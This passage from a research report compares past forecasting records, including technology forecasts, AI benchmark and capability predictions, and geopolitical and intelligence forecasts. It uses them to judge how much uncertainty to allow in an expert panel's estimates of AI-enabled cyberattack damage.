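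| Forecasts | Test of success | Share successful |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | Event close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | Event close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Kahn and Wiener, all fields, 33 years ahead | Panel judged the forecast good and timely | under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener, computers and communications | Panel judged the forecast good and timely | about 80% |
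| Kott and Perconti, 20 to 30 years ahead | Working system exists anywhere | 76% or more |

The gap between 14% and 76% probably has more to do with the scoring than with the forecasters. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if any developed country had demonstrated a working system, put one on sale or begun using one experimentally by 2020. A technology that arrived ten years early still counted as a success, whereas Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. The Army scientists could also give partial credit. Before the scoring, Kott and Perconti removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made the test harder, and left out statements too vague to assess, which made it easier.

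Vagueness limits all of these collections. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related study that Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, prepared for the Pentagon in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Forecasters who commit to a date and a measurable event may differ from those who don't, so the first group's accuracy is weak evidence of the second's. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed such studies in 2019 for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, found that they all had many of the same limitations.

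The biggest problem for calibration is that the forecasters rarely said how confident they were. A 38% success rate is poor if they were nearly certain and fine if they thought each event had a 40% chance, so nobody can calculate *u* from it. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, since "very likely" is a verbal probability. Fewer than half of the innovations they called very likely arrived on time, which shows clear overconfidence. In computing and communications, though, about 80% did, which is roughly what "very likely" means.

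Fye's team also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti similarly found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than those about weapons and other physical systems. This is mildly encouraging for predictions of what AI will be able to do, but less so for predictions of damage, which also depends on what criminals and their victims do with AI.

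### How closely does an AI panel resemble these forecasters?

This record is worth taking seriously because its large misses came from the kind of surprise that could also upset an estimate of AI damage. People migrated when demographers had not expected them to, and governments and markets pushed down the price of solar power. According to New Space Economy, US energy forecasters of the 1950s to 1970s also failed to foresee how much more efficiently people would use energy after the oil embargoes. The record of physical constants contains no surprises of this kind.

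However, the two sets behind Shlyakhter's *u* of 3 contain fewer independent tests than their size suggests. One organisation made all the population projections at one time, and one agency made all the energy projections for a single year. Shlyakhter argued that the energy errors were mostly independent, because about as many were too high as too low and they showed no strong trends. But a recession or a change in oil prices in 1990 would have affected many of the 180 sectors at once. Kaack and colleagues covered more years, so their 14% is stronger evidence that the EIA's ranges were too narrow.

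The ranges also had different purposes. The EIA's scenarios show how its projections change when a few assumptions change, and its main projection leaves out future changes in the law. Some forecasters do not treat accuracy as the main goal, and according to a report from the US National Academies, a technology forecast can succeed without it. An AI panel that states a 68% range has at least considered the chance of being wrong, and might be better calibrated for that reason. But the energy experts who stated probabilities in Meng's study still did worse than simple trend lines.

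The most serious difficulty is that population and many energy quantities change slowly, so forecasters give them narrow ranges. If a population projection has a standard error of 2%, the eight standard errors that *u* = 3 requires come to 16%, which is a sensible allowance for unexpected migration. The panel's standard error is a factor of three, so eight of them multiply to a factor of more than 6,000, and few people would accept that much uncertainty about cybercrime. A group that starts with a range as wide as the panel's has probably allowed for some of the surprises that the UN's demographers left out, and *u* = 3 would then correct for them twice.

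## What does the record of AI predictions show?

People have predicted AI progress since the 1950s, and the direction of their errors has changed. The early researchers who put a date on human-level AI expected it much too soon. Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve, so correcting for the early optimism would have made their forecasts worse.

### Dates for human-level AI

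In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual in giving ranges. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original text of many early predictions, reports that Good guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 Good predicted a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity for about 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine exists yet, so if the ten years were a standard error, the normalised error is already 3.2 and growing.

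Some of the best-known early predictions are weaker evidence. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. These forecasts don't seem especially optimistic, as AI Impacts noted in *Michie and overoptimism*. But more than 50 years have passed, so the 59% who expected it within 50 years were too early.

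The standard analysis of these dates is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 dates from experts, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as were 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise brought no visible benefit and that anyone using such a date should dramatically increase the uncertainty around it. They found no support for the popular joke that experts predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

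The database can't be used to work out how much to increase the uncertainty, though. Armstrong reduced every prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range, so there are no ranges to compare with outcomes. Also, until human-level AI exists, the only predictions that can be shown wrong are the ones that were too early, and a prediction of 2150 can't be shown wrong yet. Fifteen failures out of 95 therefore show that some people were too optimistic, but not that the whole group was.

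These predictions also came from people who chose to publish a date. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions after AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added a few more. The six predictions from before 1980 all put AI closer than the median of 30 years away, while later predictions were more spread out. Surveys of similar people tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements did, so the famous early optimism comes largely from a handful of outspoken people.

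### Test scores since 2021

Recent forecasts are easier to score because they concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for AI models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Progress was much faster than they expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, even though they knew about the earlier surprise.

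The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better documented case. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people, who were either experts on particular dangers or superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in past tournaments. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had been resolved by mid-2025. For four of the resolved questions about AI progress, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

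| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | *x*, superforecasters | *x*, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

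The last two columns give rough conversions of the probabilities into normalised errors, assuming that each probability is the chance of progress at least that fast and that each forecast follows a bell curve. Under these assumptions, well-calibrated forecasters' probabilities would average about 50% over many independent questions, and their normalised errors would average zero.

The superforecasters did worse on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities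 that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

These forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. These forecasts were 60 and 32 times the actual figure of 0.01 million tonnes.

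The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader replied that this meant five problems out of 15, when earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks.

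In April 2026 the panel forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, in hours of human expert time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

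In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, who is on the panel, compared its forecasts and several others with what had happened (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had done somewhat better. Todd had expected faster progress than most but had still underestimated it. For example, Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result was within the stated interval, and the other two underestimated progress.

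Comparing forecasts with results before the deadlines have passed overstates how often forecasts were too low. If someone forecasts 32% for the end of 2026, a score of 40% in 2025 already shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can call a forecast too high until the deadline. Similarly, the tournament's forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so that question could only be settled by 2025 if AI progressed quickly. Questions with a fixed date, such as those on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, don't have this problem, and the forecasters in 2022 were too low on all three.

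### Forecasters who were close, or too fast

People who already expected rapid progress did much better. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey from AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments. Most came through its newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

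| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
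| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two rows have a second starting figure because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open, which probably helped some forecasters. Even so, the benchmark forecasts were good, except that they were clearly too low on Cybench and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. Cybench is the benchmark most relevant to a panel on cyberattacks. Based on the reasons people gave, Epoch AI suspects that some didn't extrapolate the existing trend and that others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

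By contrast, the scenario *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, overestimated the pace of progress. It describes AI taking over most AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's authors, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. The estimate depends on the method. In the original grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later.

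Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that allowing six to 18 months for developments they expected within six would have worked fairly well. Superforecasters, by contrast, expected progress over the same months to be slower than it was. An AI risk panel would therefore need a different correction depending on which group its members came from.

### When would AI solve a famous mathematics problem?

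The largest recent miss comes from surveys of AI researchers. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when various tasks would become feasible. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. One task was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The combined forecast gave this an even chance of being feasible within 27 years, the longest wait of the 39 tasks. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, which Todd cites, the median answer was about 2054.

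OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found by working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passes several proof checkers.

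The wait was therefore about three years from the 2023 survey, which suggested 27, and under two years from the 2024 survey, which suggested about 30. If the researchers had given those medians the cyberattack panel's uncertainty factor of three, the normalised errors would have been about −2 and −2.5. The 2024 survey was further off even though the researchers had seen another year of progress.

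Few others predicted it. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because solving it would take insight rather than steady work. They thought such predictions needed much larger error bars, and in this case they were right.

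Other answers in these surveys vary a good deal with the wording of the question. Half of the 2023 respondents named the year by which something had a given chance of happening, and half gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's even-odds date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The combined date was 2047. For a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, it was 2116. Part of any error in such a forecast would therefore come from the question's wording.

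### Forecasts of what AI does in the world

A panel on cyberattack damage has to estimate an effect of AI on people, which is a different task from predicting what a model can do. Fewer forecasts of effects than of capabilities have been scored, and some were too high while others were too low. The AI Digest forecasters, who were close on most benchmarks, predicted about half the revenue that AI companies earned and about three times the actual level of public concern about technology.

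The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling from there would have given only $19 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple when it grew nearly fivefold. OpenAI's revenue also slightly exceeded *AI 2027*'s prediction, although the scenario's measurable predictions as a whole overestimated the pace of progress. In the scenario, the largest AI company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's real figure at around $65 billion.

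Forecasts about the wider economy have been more moderate and, so far, more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The typical panel forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, a little below the actual share of 5.7%.

The AI Digest survey also asked about danger, using the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three rose. That is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low, because if the probabilities were right and the three events were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time. The forecasters'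 rationales are more informative, because many doubted that a model could meaningfully help people without expertise create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could.

The forecasts of events closest to catastrophe come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and leading models now outperform expert virologists on that test. Epoch AI says the study found that both groups drastically underestimated how much AI could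 help.

Active Site, a research organisation, later ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's practical laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of the trial with its result. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology, the reverse of the pattern for AI benchmarks in 2022. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which suggests that the models helped less than forecasters had expected.

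In biology, forecasters seem to have underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in a laboratory. Neither result tests the 0.3% or 1.5% figures, which are for 2028. At either figure, that year would probably pass without an epidemic.

Murray and colleagues tell the experts on their cyberattack panel what the attackers' AI can do, so an expert who is wrong about when such a model will arrive can still give a good answer. The relevant record for calibrating the panel's estimates would therefore be past errors about AI's effects, which have no consistent direction.

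### Would wider ranges have helped?

The 2022 tournament shows why the answer depends on the kind of error. The experts' four forecasts missed by between 0.2 and 1.4 standard errors, and the typical miss was 0.9. Good standard errors should produce misses of about that size, so the experts' ranges were not too narrow. But all four forecasts were too low. Raising each one by 0.7 standard errors would leave no miss larger than about 0.7 standard errors in either direction.

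The superforecasters' typical error was 1.5, so a wider range would have helped them, but it would also have added probability to very slow progress, which they had already overrated. Moving their forecasts up by 1.4 standard errors removes most of the problem without widening the range. In the mathematics surveys, a wider range centred on 2054 would likewise have put much of its extra probability in the second half of the century.

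Four errors in the same direction may reflect only one surprise, because the same language models that improved on MATH also improved on MMLU and won gold at the Olympiad. A well-calibrated forecaster who was unlucky about the general pace of language models would have been wrong on all four questions. But bad luck is a poor explanation because forecasters underestimated progress repeatedly: in 2021, in the contest for 2023, and on the panel in late 2025.

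Even when past forecasts show a real bias, it is hard to use that bias to correct new ones, because forecasters can learn from their errors. Todd blames the early misses on expecting a speed-up that began in 2024 to fade and on misjudging how fast benchmark scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since. Experts who join an AI risk panel after the proofs of autumn 2026 have probably made some correction of their own, so anyone who shifts their estimates again may overshoot. Kaack and colleagues found a similar problem with energy projections, which usually became less accurate when adjusted by their typical past error.

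### The case for and against borrowing from AI forecasters

This record has an advantage over the others because it is about AI. It also covers the kinds of people who would sit on an AI risk panel, and many of them gave explicit probabilities, which the government energy forecasters never did. If such people tend to misjudge AI in a particular way, the pattern should appear in this record.

The record also provides a rough check on the panel's factor of three. AI Digest's forecasters were wrong by a factor of 1.9 on revenue and 3.2 on public concern, and the panel forecast of AI-assisted work was wrong by a factor of 1.4. If a factor of three is one standard error, these are normalised errors of about 0.6, −1.1 and 0.3, so a factor of three looks reasonable for effects a year or less ahead. But the forecasts are medians of many people's estimates, which tend to be more accurate than one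 person's, and three cases are too few to show much about how often larger errors occur. The forecasters could also start from recent measurements of all three quantities, which don't exist for the damage from a kind of attack that has never happened.

Nearly all the scored forecasts also looked only a few months to three years ahead. The first AI Impacts survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), noted that many of its milestones were due within a decade and would eventually show how reliable individual experts were. Nine years later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still lists a lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. It adds that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, so even the questions people can score don't stay useful for long.

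Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of harm. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code, so a high score doesn't mean AI can do that research. A high score on Cybench doesn't show how many criminals will use the model or what their victims will lose.

Most benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so a forecaster who expects 62% can be too low by at most 38 percentage points. These forecasts therefore can't reveal long tails like those Bailey found in physics. Damage has no such ceiling, and the regulator's limit is ten times the panel's median. Among the recent AI forecasts, only the researchers' date for a famous mathematical proof missed by a factor that large, and one case is too few to estimate how often such misses happen.

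## What does the record of geopolitical forecasting show?

Since the 1980s, researchers have asked people for explicit probabilities of political events and compared them with what happened. This record has more scored probabilities than any other candidate, but it contains errors in both directions. National security officials who answered a quick survey were far too confident, while intelligence analysts who wrote reports for their government were not confident enough.

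### From political experts to superforecasters

Tetlock studied political experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts to rate the likelihood of each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. A summary of the book gives the example of whether a government would retain, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. Most questions looked one to five years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts struggled to beat people from other fields, or predictions based on past frequencies for things like changes of leader.

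IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, then ran four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed, and participants made over a million forecasts of about 500 events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. According to *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), recruits needed at least a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests.

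In the first year, 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The average question was open for 56 days, according to *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

The researchers graded forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

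The project put its most accurate forecasters, called superforecasters, in teams. *The BIN Model of Forecasting* (Satopää et al.) found that training, teamwork and talent selection improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgments.

### Officials who were too confident

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials took a survey as part of their courses at four military education programmes. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

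Statements that officials rated 80% likely were true 55% of the time. Those rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time. Statements rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Participants in the Good Judgment Project were much better calibrated than the officials. Events they rated at 80% happened 75% of the time, and events they rated at 95% happened 85% of the time. The officials did about as badly as people recruited online for one of the same surveys.

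The statements that the officials rated as more likely were more often true. But their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Making every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

Friedman also had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have scored better with more cautious answers. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't read this, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a panel, but the trained officials still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

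The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they read. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100%, but they came to 110%. An AI panel might therefore give a higher chance of catastrophe if asked whether damage will exceed a limit than if asked whether damage will stay below that limit.

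### Analysts who were too cautious

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 predictions from intelligence reports that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each prediction a numerical probability in internal drafts, and outside experts judged whether the predicted events had happened.

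The forecasts were very good. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, with an average Brier score of 0.074. They were also underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The best correction for this turns a forecast of 75% into 92% and one of 90% into 99%.

Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. Giving these forecasts partial scores and including them raised the average Brier score only to 0.090. In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they translated words such as "likely" into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

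### Why the two groups differ

Friedman's officials answered questions written by someone else, on subjects that many of them had no reason to know about. The Canadian analysts instead wrote their own predictions about regions they specialised in, consulted other experts and had to defend each prediction to a manager. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability made the analysts cautious. In support, they found that the analysts were more underconfident on subjects that mattered more to policymakers.

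The difficulty of the questions probably matters too. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and it is hard to be overconfident when you are right 94% of the time, according to a Policy Options article about the Canadian study. But easy questions can't fully explain the analysts' underconfidence, because they were more underconfident on their harder forecasts.

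The surveys were also mostly about things that were already true or false, and only 2,546 of the officials' judgments were forecasts. The officials were even more overconfident on the forecasts, although Friedman notes that those questions may have been harder.

An AI risk panel resembles both groups. Its members are specialists who discuss their estimates with colleagues, like the analysts. But they are more like the officials in that they answer questions the modellers wrote and have no record of past results on catastrophes to learn from. Mandel and Barnes advise against copying their correction, even at other intelligence agencies, until an agency has studied its own forecasts, and that advice applies more strongly to a panel in another field.

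### Why pooled forecasts need sharpening

The tournament teams combined many people's forecasts into one, and the simple average turned out to be too close to 50%. One reason Baron and colleagues give is that someone who should say 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many. Random errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%, though they don't affect the median.

The other reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose four forecasters start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that justifies moving to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Someone with all four pieces would multiply the odds and get about 5 to 1, or 84%. The average of the four forecasts is still 60%, even though no forecaster has made a mistake.

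Extremizing corrects for this. The usual formula is

p' = p^*a* / (p^*a* + (1 − p)^*a*)

where p is the pooled probability and p' is the corrected one. The formula raises the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A value of *a* below 1 softens the forecast instead, so *a* = 0.5 turns 80% into 67%.

Baron and colleagues looked for the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score on 80 questions from the first tournament year, separately for people who rated themselves as more or less expert on a question. Mandel and Barnes used the same formula on the Canadian forecasts. The first two rows of the table below are calculated from the hit rates at 80% that Friedman reports.

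| Forecasts | *a* | What 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials | 0.14 | 55% |
| Individual tournament forecasters | 0.79 | 75% |
| Tournament median, more expert | 1.78 | 92% |
| Canadian intelligence reports | 2.2 | 95% |
| Tournament median, less expert | 2.34 | 96% |
| Tournament mean, more expert | 2.43 | 97% |
| Tournament mean, less expert | 3.08 | 99% |

The tournament rows show that individual forecasters can be overconfident while the average of their forecasts is underconfident. Anyone who uses this record to correct a new estimate therefore needs to know whether that estimate comes from one person or a group.

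The tournament values may be somewhat too high. Baron and colleagues dropped one question as a near miss and another as misleading, and the average forecast on the misleading one had favoured the wrong outcome. Sharpening makes such forecasts worse, so leaving them out favours a larger *a*. Other evidence supports the general method, though. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a similar one-parameter method on 69 geopolitical events and found that it beat several common ways of pooling forecasts. The post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the analyst still has to choose the parameter.

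The case for extremizing is weaker for a panel of AI experts than for a tournament crowd. Panel members have probably read many of the same papers and heard each other's arguments. If everyone has the same evidence, averaging their forecasts adds no information, and *a* should be close to 1 even if the experts are well calibrated.

The formula can also move an estimate of a rare event in the wrong direction. It pushes probabilities away from 50%, but *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* and *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* both explain that it should push them away from the probability forecasters would have given before seeing their own evidence. Suppose that probability is 1%, and two forecasters each find independent evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. The combined evidence justifies about 22%, but the usual formula with *a* = 2 would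 lower the pooled 5% to 0.3%.

Softening has a similar problem. Friedman advises officials to treat the probability of an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than to 10%. This advice makes sense for a survey in which many of the unlikely-looking statements were true, but it would be absurd for a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Long-range political forecasts that can be scored are hard to find. Many were too vague, and Open Philanthropy notes that the data needed to check others may no longer exist. Tetlock and colleagues had a small usable set from the earlier study. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also made forecasts about border changes and secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

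The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show what a forecaster would have scored by giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change occurred, a share nobody could have known in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
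| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts of both nuclear proliferation and border changes became less accurate the further ahead they reached, but accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast for borders. Specialist knowledge improved accuracy only for nuclear proliferation. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a 2024 reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation has more regular causes, since a country needs certain technology and a strong motive, while borders change for many different local reasons.

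Calibration held up better than accuracy. Averaged over all three periods, stated probabilities were typically within about five percentage points of the actual frequencies. Most of the error came from forecasters failing to identify which countries would change. Long-range forecasters can therefore avoid overconfidence if they know how often such changes occur.

This is still a small study, and the researchers chose questions on which forecasters had a chance of doing well. It involved 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the results provide little evidence about whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

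### Adversaries, deadlines and rare disasters

Political forecasters have to predict people who hide their plans and react to what others do, as does anyone estimating damage from cybercriminals. The physics record doesn't test this ability, and energy projections test it only a little. Tournament forecasts are also scored more strictly than energy projections, because forecasters stated their confidence and the questions had rules for deciding the answer.

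The tournaments are a weaker guide to unprecedented risks because most of their questions concerned familiar events over a few months. Elections, resignations and ceasefires have happened many times, so a forecaster can start from a known frequency and adjust it, but a new kind of attack has no known frequency. Superforecasters are skilled at questions about familiar events, yet they still underestimated AI progress in 2022.

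The record also covers far fewer events than the number of forecasts suggests. A million tournament forecasts concerned only about 500 events, and the officials' 63,130 judgments covered a little over 250 questions. To find out whether events rated at 2% happen 2% of the time rather than 5%, researchers would need roughly 200 independent questions with forecasts near 2%. The cyberattack regulator needs to know about probabilities of this size.

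In 1997 Tetlock also asked forecasters how likely it was that anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years and within 100. Nuclear war is the closest case here to an AI catastrophe, and it had never happened between two nuclear powers. Proliferation specialists gave average chances of 5% and 40%, which are consistent, because a constant risk of 5% a decade compounds to 40% over a century. The other forecasters gave 13% and 42%, but a constant 13% a decade compounds to 75%. Anyone can check a panel's estimates of AI risk for this kind of inconsistency without waiting for a catastrophe.

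No one used a nuclear weapon in the following 25 years, so the specialists scored better. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse than the others (0.85 against 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true annual risk in those years was 5%, and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

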